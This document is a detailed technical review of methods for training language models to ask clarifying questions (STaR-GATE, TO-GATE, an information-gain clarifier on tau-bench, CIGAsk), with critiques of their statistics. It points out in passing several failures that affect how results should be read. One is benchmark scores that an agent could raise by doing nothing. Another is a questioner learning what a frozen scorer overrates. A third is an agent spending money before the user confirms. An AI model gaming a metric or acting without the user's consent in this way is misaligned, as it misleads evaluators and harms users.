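Andukuri and colleagues measured the gold response's log-likelihood for the 500 test pairs under four conditions, always with the original Mistral as the scoring model. Giving the model only the request sets a floor, and giving it the full persona sets a rough ceiling. A dialogue could in principle exceed that ceiling by picking out the parts of the persona that matter for the request. The other two conditions used the right-persona and wrong-persona dialogues already described, and the likelihood rose over the rounds in both. Each of these two averages covers 5,000 dialogues, ten per pair.

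Making the gold response more likely is only useful if the model's own answers improve. As a test, GPT-4 was given the request, the persona and two answers in random order, one from the trained model and one from the original, and chose the answer that suited the user better. After two rounds, it chose the trained model's answer in 72% of cases.

The original model also interviewed the user before answering, under the same kind of prompt. The 72% win rate therefore measures what training adds to prompting, not the benefit of asking questions over answering immediately. Each win rate comes from about 300 comparisons, which would give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points if they were independent. But the comparisons involve only ten test personas, so the real uncertainty is larger.

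GPT-4 also wrote the personas and the gold responses, and Andukuri and colleagues report no human judgements. The judge was prompted to choose the answer more aligned with the user's background and preferences, which may not be the one that gives better advice.

The gain shrank when another model played the user at test time. The win rate was 65% after two rounds with Mistral-7B as the user, and it peaked at 62% after one round with Gemma-7B. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these smaller models may be worse at playing a person, but they also recommend training with several simulated users. The experiment can't show whether the gain shrank for that reason or because the questioner had adapted to Mixtral's way of replying.

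In an experiment added in the August 2024 revision, Andukuri and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the questioner, the simulated user and the writer of the gold responses. After one round, the trained model won 65% of comparisons against the untrained Llama-3. It won 66% when GPT-4 wrote the gold responses, a difference far smaller than the sampling error. It seems that a gold response can be useful for ranking dialogues without being the best answer available, provided that its writer knew the persona. They call the experiment exploratory.

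### Where likelihood and answer quality diverge

Andukuri and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Likelihood of the gold response | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Rises over the rounds | Up to 72% |
| No appended answer | Slightly lower than the full method | Falls over the rounds |
| Gold response appended instead of the model's own answer | Slightly higher than the full method | Falls at first, then returns to 50% |
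| Trained model asks, original model answers | Same dialogues as the full method | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

Without the appended answer, the model did forget how to respond. When the software asked it for its final advice to Zara, it replied with another question, about how she planned to highlight her research experience. The likelihood score fell only slightly, because the scoring model is given the dialogue but not the questioner's final answer, so a questioner that can no longer answer anything may still score well.

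The version that trained on gold responses scored a little higher on likelihood than the full method, but its answers were no better than the untrained model's. Its advice to Zara called her a writer and suggested that she practise with her pet python, Nimbus, though her persona includes neither a writing career nor a python. Andukuri and colleagues trace such inventions to the gold responses, which contain details from the persona that the dialogue never brought up. Training a model to produce details that are missing from the dialogue teaches it to make up personal facts.

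Andukuri and colleagues had expected this version's likelihood to be higher because the questioner learns to write gold responses. But in their formula, the original Mistral computes the likelihood, and it never trains on gold responses, so the higher likelihood must come from the questions and the user's replies to them. Training on gold responses may have taught the questioner which topics those responses tend to mention. In the published example, it asked Zara about her free time.

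In the fourth version, the trained model held the conversation and the original Mistral wrote the answer. GPT-4 compared these answers with those the original Mistral gave after its own conversation. The answers that followed the trained model's questions won 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three, so better questions alone account for only a small part of the 72%. Most of the gain seems to come from how the trained model uses the replies. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the original model never learned to use a conversation history. If so, the appended answers, which they added to keep responses from drifting, also taught the model to build on a dialogue in its responses. They did not report the reverse test, in which the trained model answers after the original model's questions.

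In the third round, the gold response's likelihood under the original Mistral kept rising, but the answers Mistral wrote after reading the questioner's dialogues were no better than those it wrote after asking its own questions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that likelihood measures the worth of a question. A reply can make some of the gold response's words easier to predict without changing what the model itself would write. With 300 comparisons per figure, part of the drop from 57% to 50% may be chance, but a measure of useful information should at least not have risen while that figure fell.

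### Penalising the worst dialogue

Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, object that STaR-GATE learns only from the best dialogue and never penalises bad ones, so the questioner keeps asking irrelevant questions. Their system uses the same kind of data, also samples ten dialogues and scores them the same way, but it keeps the worst dialogue as well as the best.

To learn from the pair it uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training on human preferences. DPO compares a preferred text $y_w$ with a rejected text $y_l$ and minimises

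$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a fixed reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred text more probable than it was under the reference model, or the rejected text less probable, or both.

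The number $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference model. Dou and Liu set it to 0.1. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the log-probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text must then be log(9)/0.1 ≈ 22 nats higher than under the reference model. If the questions contain 150 tokens in total, a shift of about 0.15 nats per token could achieve this, which is a noticeable change in the model's behaviour.

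In each round of TO-GATE, the questioner writes one answer after the best dialogue and another after the worst. Training then has two steps. The first fine-tunes the questioner on the best dialogue and its answer, as in STaR-GATE. The second applies DPO to both dialogues, using the fine-tuned model as the reference. The 2025 version samples new dialogues from the fine-tuned model before DPO, so that the rejected dialogues are mistakes this model still makes.

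DPO runs on the questions and on the final answers, with a separate loss for each. Dou and Liu call the answer part the summariser. Despite the name, the summariser is no separate model. It consists of the loss on the answers and a weight $\lambda$ that balances it against the loss on the questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} L_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} L_{\text{answers}}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the answers receive two thirds of the weight. The procedure doesn't compare the two answers directly. It treats the answer after the best dialogue as preferred even if the other one is better, so any error in ranking the dialogues also affects the training of the answers.

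The two answers also follow different dialogues, which is a problem for DPO's derivation. The derivation contains a normalising constant that depends on the input and cancels only if both answers have the same input. Dou and Liu write both answers as responses to the request alone, so the constant cancels. But the model has to read the user's replies to use them, and then the two inputs differ. The loss may still work as a training signal, but the derivation no longer guarantees what it optimises.

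### What TO-GATE gained

In the conference version, *TO-GATE* (2026), Dou and Liu tested the method with two questioners, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. As in STaR-GATE, GPT-4 chose between the trained model's answer and the untrained model's. It made each comparison twice, once with the trained model's answer first and once with it second. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Questioner | Method | Trained answer first | Trained answer second | Average |
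|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | STaR-GATE | 82 | 66 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO alone | 74 | 49 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | TO-GATE | 90 | 76 | 83 |
| Gemma-7B | STaR-GATE | 86 | 69 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | DPO alone | 67 | 46 | 57 |
| Gemma-7B | TO-GATE | 86 | 77 | 82 |

TO-GATE beats STaR-GATE by 9.3 percentage points with Mistral and by 3.7 with Gemma. GPT-4's preference for whichever answer it reads first is larger than either gain, at 16 points for STaR-GATE with Mistral, so a comparison that used only one order would be weak evidence. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, and Andukuri and colleagues' random order removes it on average. Dou and Liu's rerun of STaR-GATE scored 74%, close to the original 72%.

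Using DPO alone, without the fine-tuning step, did worse than STaR-GATE with both questioners. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the automatically generated dialogues. The comparison suggests that imitating good dialogues accounts for most of the improvement, and that contrasting them with bad ones helps only after the questioner has been fine-tuned on the good ones.

It is less certain that the contrast itself produced the extra points. A round of TO-GATE trains the model twice, and in the 2026 algorithm each new round continues from the current weights, whereas STaR-GATE restarts from the original model. Dou and Liu do not report a version given the same amount of extra training on good dialogues only. Their closest test removes the contrast on questions, which lowers the win rate from 83.2% to 77.5%. Removing the summariser lowers it to 81.0%, but a drop of about two points could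 easily be chance.

Changing $\lambda$ had little effect on the win rate, which after one round was 77.7%, 78.7%, 77.2% and 75.6% for values of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The 2025 version gives $\lambda$ as 0.33, which puts a quarter of the weight on the answers, and the 2026 version gives it as 2. Both versions report the same main results for Mistral, so it is unclear which setting produced them. Dou and Liu also trained every method for several rounds and kept the best round for each. If they chose it by the test win rate, all the averages in the table are somewhat too high.

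Here too, the gold response's likelihood kept rising during training, but after two rounds the win rates no longer rose steadily with it. Dou and Liu sorted 300 test cases by whether the questions and the final answer were good or bad. Good questions mostly led to good answers, but STaR-GATE and DPO also produced cases in which good questions preceded a bad answer. The separate loss on answers is meant to reduce this problem.

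### Selecting the best dialogue or contrasting it with the worst

STaR-GATE doesn't penalise bad dialogues directly, but it can make them less likely, because probabilities sum to one and raising those of the chosen dialogues lowers those of others. Suppose that 30% of a questioner's dialogues are irrelevant and that these always score lowest. If the best of every ten dialogues is chosen, an irrelevant one is chosen only when all ten are irrelevant, which happens about six times in a million. A model that copied the chosen dialogues perfectly would practically stop asking irrelevant questions after one round.

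Perfect copying would also compound over the rounds. The scoring model is frozen, so the ranking of dialogues stays the same, and picking the best of ten each round would amount to picking the best of 100 after two rounds and the best of 1,000 after three. Each round still moves the questioner only a limited distance. If the score has no ties, the distribution of the best of $N$ samples has a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ from the distribution they were drawn from, which for ten samples is 1.40 nats over a whole dialogue.

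Real training falls short of this ideal for two reasons. Fine-tuning copies the winning dialogues imperfectly, especially when it starts from the original model each time. The questioner can also copy only its own half of the dialogue, so it can't reproduce a win that came from the simulated user happening to give a generous reply to an ordinary question. The contrast in TO-GATE removes bad questions faster, but luck affects it too, because an unhelpful reply can put a good question in last place.

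DPO also carries a risk that imitating only the top dialogue does not. One request in the data asks how to contact a member of Congress, and the answer hardly depends on who is asking, so all ten dialogues may give the gold response nearly the same likelihood. Imitating the top one would then do no harm, but DPO would also push the model away from the bottom one, which is about as good, as strongly as if it were much worse. Dou and Liu's algorithm sets no minimum gap between the two scores. Skipping pairs with a small gap would be an easy fix.

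Both methods score each dialogue of up to three turns as a whole. The model is therefore trained to imitate a useless second question if it appears in the best dialogue, and to make a good opening question less likely if it appears in the worst.

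## Rewarding each question by the gain in likelihood of the user's goal

Scoring each question separately, instead of scoring whole dialogues, can also teach a model when not to ask. Deng and colleagues do this, giving the questioner the option to stay silent. They tested the method with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order.

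The tasks are customer-service simulations from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent talks to a simulated user whose instructions it can't see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. Software counts the task as a success only if the shop's database ends in the single correct state and the agent gave the user any required figures.

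Deng and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and add a separate model, which they call a clarifier, to ask questions. The clarifier is built on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The agent can still talk to the user directly, so in the baseline without a clarifier, it has to ask its own questions.

### One decision after each tool call

Each time the agent gets a tool result, the questioner reads the history and outputs either "NO", or "YES" followed by one question. It is prompted not to repeat a question or ask for anything the tools could look up. If it asks, the user replies before the agent acts again. In a typical retail case, a tool call fails because a detail is missing, the questioner asks for the detail, and the agent repeats the call correctly.

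To collect training data, Deng and colleagues ran 500 retail conversations with Qwen3-8B as both agent and user and the larger Qwen3-32B as a temporary questioner. They kept only the first 16 agent steps of each conversation, which gave 2,676 decision points, each pairing a conversation history with the user's goal. Nobody labelled questions as good or bad, and Qwen3-8B doesn't learn from the questions Qwen3-32B wrote.

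A language model rewrote each goal into plain sentences, removing personality descriptions and code-like punctuation. The one full example that Deng and colleagues publish contains an error. The original goal lists an office chair with no armrests and a high back, and leaves its replacement blank. The rewritten goal misplaces the "none" that described the armrests, so the customer seems to want to exchange a high back for none. Deng and colleagues don't say how often such errors occurred.

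The software also cuts the questioner's conversation history to 1,400 tokens, removing the oldest text first, so in a long conversation the user's opening request may be missing.

At each training step, the software draws 16 decision points and samples eight outputs for each. Qwen3-14B, acting as a strict simulated user, answers the questions. The questioner model then uses its current weights to compute the gain for each output, comparing the likelihood of the user's goal before and after, and DAPO updates those weights. DAPO's clipping stops encouraging a good token once its probability reaches 1.28 times its value at sampling, and stops discouraging a bad token once its probability falls to 0.8 times that value. A full run takes 7 to 12 hours on four GPUs.

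The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 nats per token by step 200 and kept rising. At 0.15, a typical token of the goal is 16% more probable after the exchange. Because the scoring model is also being trained, the reward could also have grown because the model got worse at predicting the goal before the question. The training curves show no sign of this, as the "before" likelihood fluctuated without a clear trend while the gap to the "after" likelihood widened.

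The published results come from step 670 of 2,010, about four passes through the data. Deng and colleagues don't explain this choice. If they chose that step based on its test results, the figures for the trained questioner are somewhat too high.

### Staying silent earns zero

Abstaining gets a reward of zero and there is no penalty for asking a question, so asking gets a higher reward whenever the reply makes the goal even slightly more probable. Abstaining is better only when an exchange lowers the goal's likelihood, as the sneaker confirmation did.

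Whether the questioner learns to abstain therefore depends on which questions it happened to sample in the same group. Suppose a customer has already explained everything, and the eight outputs are six pointless questions and two abstentions. If each pointless question scores −0.05, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the questions −0.58. If each one scores +0.05, the signs of the advantages flip, and training pushes the questioner towards pointless questions just as strongly. The sneaker confirmation's shift of −0.054 was about this size.

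Training therefore teaches the questioner to ask fewer questions only if the scoring model tends to assign the goal a slightly lower likelihood after an empty exchange. That seems to have happened here, since the questioner asked 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 after. The strict user probably helped, because it answers vague questions with something like "No, that's all."

### Results with one agent

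The tests used 115 retail tasks that were not in the training data and 50 tasks from the airline domain, which the questioner had never seen. The simulated user was more forthcoming than the strict one. The table gives success rates in per cent with Qwen3-8B as the agent, and the average weights the two domains equally.

| Questioner | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task | Total steps |
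|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a judge's marks | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained on the "after" likelihood only | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the full gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20 | 16 | 18 | 0 | 22.3 |

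The rise from 15.4% to 17.8% amounts to two more retail tasks out of 115 and one or two more airline tasks out of 50. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of a single airline score near 15% would be about five points. Running the same tasks with and without the questioner makes the comparison more precise than that, but a gain of one or two tasks is still too small to mean much.

Deng and colleagues average each figure over three runs, apparently of the test rather than the training. The baseline's 14.3% can't come from three full runs of 50 tasks, because the nearest possible averages are 14.0% and 14.7%. It may come from a different number of tasks or runs.

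The last row suggests that this agent failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. Even when the user stated the whole goal in the first message, the agent failed 82% of the time. Its success rate was only 2.6 points higher when it knew the whole goal than when it knew little, and the trained questioner recovered 2.4 of those points. On airline tasks, the trained questioner led to a higher success rate than the full goal did, 17.3% against 16%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the agent handling details more easily when they arrive one at a time, but the difference is less than one task.

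A flaw in the airline tasks makes these low scores harder to interpret. In some τ-bench tasks, the user asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 tasks. Qwen3-8B passed about seven, so it must have failed at least 12 tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. A questioner could raise this score by making the agent less likely to act, without getting any useful information from the user. Deng and colleagues don't separate the tasks that require a change from those that don't.

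Larger untrained models did about as well as the small trained one. The agent succeeded in 18.1% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the questioner, compared with 11.9% with the untrained Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked 3.9 questions per task, three times as many as the trained model. The conversations were about equally long, however, at 24.9 steps against 25.1, because the agent took fewer other steps with DeepSeek-V3.1.

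Deng and colleagues repeated the training with two other small models. Success rose from 14.8% to 17.2% with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the questioner, and from 15.7% to 19.4% with Qwen3-4B. Both models improved in both domains. Each gain is small, but all three separately trained questioners beat their untrained versions by at least 2.4 points, which is better evidence than any one of the results.

### Results with five agents

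The same trained 1.7B questioner then worked with four other agents. The numbers of successful tasks below are calculated from the published percentages and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Agent | Retail, without → with (of 115) | Airline, without → with (of 50) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 → 28 | 7 → 9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 → 39 | 20 → 23 | 0.5 |
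| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 → 43 | 15 → 21 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 7 → 8 | 12 → 13 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 131 → 139 | 61 → 75 | |

Deng and colleagues report that average success rises from 23.6% to 27.3%, but their figures for the five agents average 27.0% after the change, so the gain is 3.4 points, not 3.7. This average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail ones. If every task counts equally, success rises from 23.3% to 25.9%.

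Results improved in all ten comparisons. If the questioner made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so the questioner probably helps a little. The size of the effect is much less certain. Six of the 14 extra airline successes come from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the untrained Qwen3-8B questioner helped that agent almost as much, raising its average to 39.6% against 39.7% for the trained one. The untrained questioner lowered success with the other four agents, so the advantage of training is clearer with them than with DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent the trained questioner helped most.

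Oddly, the gain is larger in the airline domain, which the questioner never trained on, than in retail. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill transfers. It could also be noise from a small test set, or occur because many airline tasks reward an agent that holds back.

Other differences in set-up change these scores far more than the questioner does. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 τ-bench airline tasks with a single agent program, and scores ranged from 10% for DeepSeek R1 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40% in Deng and colleagues' set-up before they added any questioner, though the two tests may have used different releases of the model. On retail tasks, Yao and colleagues measured about 61% for GPT-4o in 2024, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.5% in Deng and colleagues' set-up. One possible reason is the simulated user, which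 was GPT-4 in the 2024 test and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in the later one. A good question may not help if the simulated user garbles its instructions.

### What the ablations can show

Two ablations, which are versions of the training with one part changed, are meant to show that the likelihood gain produced the improvement.

In one, a language model judge reads the dialogue and the sampled questions, ranks the questions and scores each out of ten, without seeing the user's replies. A questioner trained on these scores matched the full method on retail tasks but scored 8.0% on airline tasks, against the full method's 17.3%. Deng and colleagues conclude that judging a question by how good it looks misses how much it would reveal. That may be true, but the retail tie doesn't support it, and the airline gap is about five tasks. The judge also had no instructions for scoring a decision not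 to ask, which may be why the questioner learned to ask too much.

The other ablation drops the "before" likelihood, which should make no difference within a group of outputs. Yet success was lower than with no questioner, and the most likely cause is how abstentions were scored.

If the software kept abstentions at zero in this version, abstaining would have scored higher than any question, because log-likelihoods are negative (−2.6 and −3.3 in the sneaker case), and the questioner would soon have stopped asking. But it asked more often than the questioner trained on the full gain. If abstentions received the likelihood of the unchanged context, training would have been the same as with the full gain. The software might instead have put an empty exchange into the "after" prompt, which could have scored abstaining too low and would fit the higher number of questions.

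The gap may also be chance, since it comes to three retail tasks and about four airline tasks, and two training runs with identical settings might differ as much. Deng and colleagues link to a public code repository (Demi-deng2/IG-clarifier on GitHub) and name the file that computes the reward, simple_reward.py. The version of that file used in the ablation would show how it treated abstentions. Testing whether the drop is real would take several training runs of each version with different random seeds, which Deng and colleagues don't report.

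A more useful control, an untrained questioner limited to about one question per task, is also missing. It would help show whether the full method, which had the best success rate and asked the fewest questions, did better because it asked fewer questions or because it asked better ones.

### How many questions to allow

Deng and colleagues limited the number of questions only for their trained questioner. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits, most clearly on airline tasks. A limit of two questions shortened conversations from 24.2 steps to 22.1 without raising the success rate. Conversations were longest, at 26.5 steps, with a limit of six. They shortened to 23.6 steps with a limit of 16 and lengthened to 25.1 beyond that.

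They explain the pattern in terms of the agent's context. A few questions don't resolve the main ambiguities. Asking more resolves them and prevents failed tool calls, but asking too many fills the context with redundant exchanges that distract the agent.

This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the average of 1.3 questions per task. A limit of 16 matters only in tasks where the questioner would otherwise ask at least 17. Given that average, at most 8% of tasks could be like that, and the real share is probably far smaller. Yet success without a limit was 17.8%, more than three percentage points below the peak.

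The results caption mentions "forced sampling", which Deng and colleagues don't define. It may mean that the questioner asked more often in this experiment than in the others. If it doesn't, much of the curve is probably variation between runs, and that variation would be larger than the 2.4 points the questioner added in the main test. Either way, the peak is higher than the 18% the agent reached when it knew the full goal from the start, so 18% is not a true upper limit.

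### When a good question comes too late

Deng and colleagues read sample conversations to find out why tasks still fail. They publish two of these conversations under failure analysis, although the task succeeds in the first.

In that first case, an airline customer says that travel insurance is "already added but not showing". The questioner asks whether reservation PEP4E0 has insurance. The agent looks up the reservation, finds none, recognises that the rules don't allow adding it after booking, and passes the customer to a human. Deng and colleagues say that without the question the agent acts wrongly. But the agent learned the answer from the lookup, and the questioner's prompt forbids questions about things the tools can look up. The question may have helped only by prompting the agent to check. The correct outcome also seems to leave the reservation unchanged, in which case an agent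 that did nothing would have passed too.

In the second case, a customer wants a cabin upgrade and will pay "up to $600". It isn't clear whether that covers the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent buys the upgrade before the questioner asks what the limit means. The answer lets the agent confirm that the cost is acceptable, but the agent has already broken the airline's rule that the customer must explicitly agree first.

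The reward can't discourage this because it measures only how much the reply reveals about the goal. A question about the budget could score well even after the money is spent. The design also makes such cases unavoidable, because the questioner runs only after a tool call and can't prevent that call. A natural remedy would be to run the questioner before any call that changes the database, but Deng and colleagues suggest training the agent and the questioner together.

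The benchmark may not detect the mistake. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after acting without the user's confirmation, because the software checks the final database and the required figures but not the order of events. An unconfirmed upgrade that turned out to be within budget could therefore count as a success.

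## Which model should do the scoring

Deng and colleagues let the questioner score its own questions, using its current weights at each point in training. STaR-GATE and CIGAsk use a frozen scorer. Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk both ways, and the version that scored its own questions gave much worse answers, although Deng and colleagues describe their own training as stable.

### What scoring costs

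To score a question, a model reads the dialogue and the reference text in one forward pass, without generating any text. If the questioner scores its own questions, it needs no second model in memory. Scoring with a frozen copy takes memory for a second set of weights, but GRPO often loads one anyway to compute its penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this reference model needs only forward passes. These can still take a lot of compute at scale, because the model has to read every generated output in full.

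Deng and colleagues probably had enough compute to score with a frozen copy of the questioner, since the copy would have had 1.7 billion parameters and their training already ran a 14-billion-parameter simulated user. They write that any sufficiently capable model could supply the probabilities, and that they chose the questioner so that the reward reflects how its own beliefs change.

That argument has a gap, because in their system a separate agent, rather than the questioner, acts on the reply. If a reply's value depends on the model that uses it, the agent's probabilities would be more relevant than the questioner's.

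### How a self-given reward drifts

Deng and colleagues detach the gradients when they compute the reward, so the update treats the reward as a fixed number and can't adjust the weights directly to raise it. But each update still changes the model that computes the next step's rewards, so the same question and reply can get different rewards at step 10 and step 600.

Suppose a table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, and half the users want each. The questioner asks for the year, and after the reply the scoring model gives the right figure a probability of 0.9. If it gave each figure 0.5 beforehand, the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats. Now suppose training has made the model overconfident, so that it gives the 2018 figure 0.98 and the 2019 figure 0.02 before the question is asked. The reward is then log(0.9/0.02) = 3.81 nats for users who want 2019 and −0.09 for those who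 want 2018, an average of 1.86. The average reward has tripled although the reply carries the same information. The extra 1.27 nats is the term $D_{\text{before}}$ in the formula for the expected gain.

Each question in a group gets this extra reward on average and abstentions get none, so asking becomes more attractive as the model becomes more overconfident.

A frozen scorer avoids this, but its mistakes stay the same throughout training, so the questioner can keep learning what the scorer overrates. This may have happened in the third round of STaR-GATE, when the gold response's likelihood under the frozen model kept rising while the same model's answers stopped improving.

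### Whether the scorer can use the reply

A reply can only raise the probability of the reference text if the scoring model can use it. STaR-GATE uses the original Mistral as its scorer, but Andukuri and colleagues concluded that this model had never learned to use a conversation history. A scorer with that weakness gives too little credit to replies that a better model could use.

The prompt also affects the score, because after a series of questions and replies, a chat model may give another question a high probability and any full answer a low one. When Andukuri and colleagues measure the gold response's likelihood, they repeat the user's request at the end of the conversation so that an answer is the natural continuation. The request for an intent summary in Deng and colleagues' method serves the same purpose.

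Sometimes the scorer also needs factual knowledge. If a user asks who won the best director award and, when asked which year, says 2012, a scorer that has learned the winners can use the year to predict the name. For a scorer that hasn't, the year barely raises the likelihood of the correct name, so the clarifying question gets almost no reward even though it was the right one to ask. Questions about a table in the context avoid this problem, because the scorer only has to find the right cell.

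### How CIGAsk works

Li and colleagues train one model, CIGAsk, both to ask and to answer. At each step it can think, ask a question or give its final answer. They started with Qwen2.5, an open model, and fine-tuned it on about 1,300 multi-turn clarification dialogues before reinforcement learning. Despite this training, the fine-tuned model never asked a question in the tests, so CIGAsk's question-asking emerged during reinforcement learning.

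GPT-4o, the simulated user, is told that it doesn't know the answer and must never give numbers or computed values. It must also keep its reply under 20 words, give only the detail the question asked for, and push back if the question is vague.

The reward has three parts. The first is the final answer's F1 score against the gold answer, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra words. The second is each question's reply-removal gain, scored by the frozen model. The third is a bonus or penalty at the end, which depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous.

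| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

For an ambiguous query, a model earns 1.3 at the end of the conversation if it asks and then answers correctly, and 0.7 if it guesses correctly without asking. The bonus for asking is necessary because a model that never asks can't learn to ask from the gain.

Li and colleagues normalise the gains separately from the end-of-conversation rewards. For each query, the software samples five conversations and normalises the gains of all their questions together. This has three consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. The weight of 0.3 on the gain cancels out, because it scales the standard deviation by the same factor. If the five conversations contain only one question, its gain equals the mean, so it gets no credit, however good it was. And because the normalised gains average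 zero, they reward some questions more than others but don't reward asking over answering.

It is also unclear whether the gain rewards the whole question. Li and colleagues place the reward at what they call the CLARIFY token. Their formula, read literally, gives the gain's advantage to that token alone, so the words of the question get only the advantage for the final result. But the formula uses the same letter for turns and tokens, so their code may credit the whole question, as Deng and colleagues' code does.

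Li and colleagues call the scorer a frozen reference policy but don't say which checkpoint it is. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* says the reference model in this kind of training is typically a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. If CIGAsk follows that practice, its scorer was trained on 1,300 dialogues in which replies matter, unlike the scorer in STaR-GATE.

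### Results on financial questions

The main test is PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text that includes 1,952 test questions. About 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. The table shows results for the 7B model.

| Version | F1, all questions | F1 where the model asked | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
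| Full method, frozen scorer | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Full method, scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The gain adds 0.051 to the overall F1, and the bonus adds 0.059. The bonus mainly determines how often the model asks, as its design suggests. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain determines how useful the questions are, but the results on queries where the model asked are hard to compare between versions, because each version chose which queries to ask about. If the test set has the same 16% of ambiguous queries, the full method asked about roughly 700 queries, and the version without the bonus asked about roughly 110.

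The full method also asks many unnecessary questions. It asks on 26% of clear queries, and because these far outnumber ambiguous ones, that comes to more than 400 questions, compared with about 270 on ambiguous queries. About three in five of the conversations in which it asked a question were therefore about queries that the dataset labels clear. The rate varies with the starting model. When Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk from Gemma-2-9B and Zephyr-7B, it asked on only 3.1% and 4.4% of clear queries, and the overall F1 was 0.774 and 0.709.

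The gain mattered more at 3B parameters. Without it, the model asked about as often, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero.

All the results come from a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Changing the ambiguity bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the F1 from 0.795 to about 0.70. If 0.3 is not a special value, much of that drop may be run-to-run variation, and the drop is larger than the improvement that the gain brings.

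Retraining on two other datasets gave similar improvements over fine-tuning alone. On AbgCoQA, a set of conversations about text passages, the F1 rose from 0.638 to 0.724. On AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous search queries, exact matches rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. Training also didn't damage ordinary question answering, since the model trained on PACIFIC scored slightly higher than the original Qwen2.5 on two sets of trivia and search questions when it had to answer directly.

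### Turns that fail to ask anything

Removing the ambiguity bonus roughly doubled the share of clarifying turns that failed. Besides answering its own questions, the model often restated the query as a declarative sentence. For the operating loss question, it might write "You want to know the operating loss carryforward amount." A restatement also gives the simulated user nothing to answer, so the user's reply carries little information.

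Li and colleagues find that without a bonus for asking, the model asks less often and fails more often when it does ask. They don't explain why the bonus improves the questions, but the way they normalise the gains may explain it. A failed turn is marked down only if the same group contains a better question to compare it with. If each of five conversations asks with a probability of 17%, independently of the others, only about a fifth of the groups have two or more conversations that ask. At 87%, practically all of them do. The bonus would then improve the questions by making comparisons possible. Conversations with several questions would weaken this effect, since two questions in one conversation can also be compared.

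The simulated user can cause failures too. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller open models that received the same information about the user's intent. With Qwen2.5-7B as the user, the F1 fell only slightly, to 0.783. With Qwen2.5-3B, it fell to 0.677, and the assistant asked questions on only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In a manual check of eight cases, the 7B user answered in line with the intent every time and the 3B user only once. When asked which expense it meant, the 3B user said research and development, although the intent was selling and administrative costs. A frozen scorer will give a good question a low score if it receives a reply like this. Even the accurate simulators were cooperative, and Li and colleagues did not test real people or models larger than 9B.

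### The frozen scorer against the model in training

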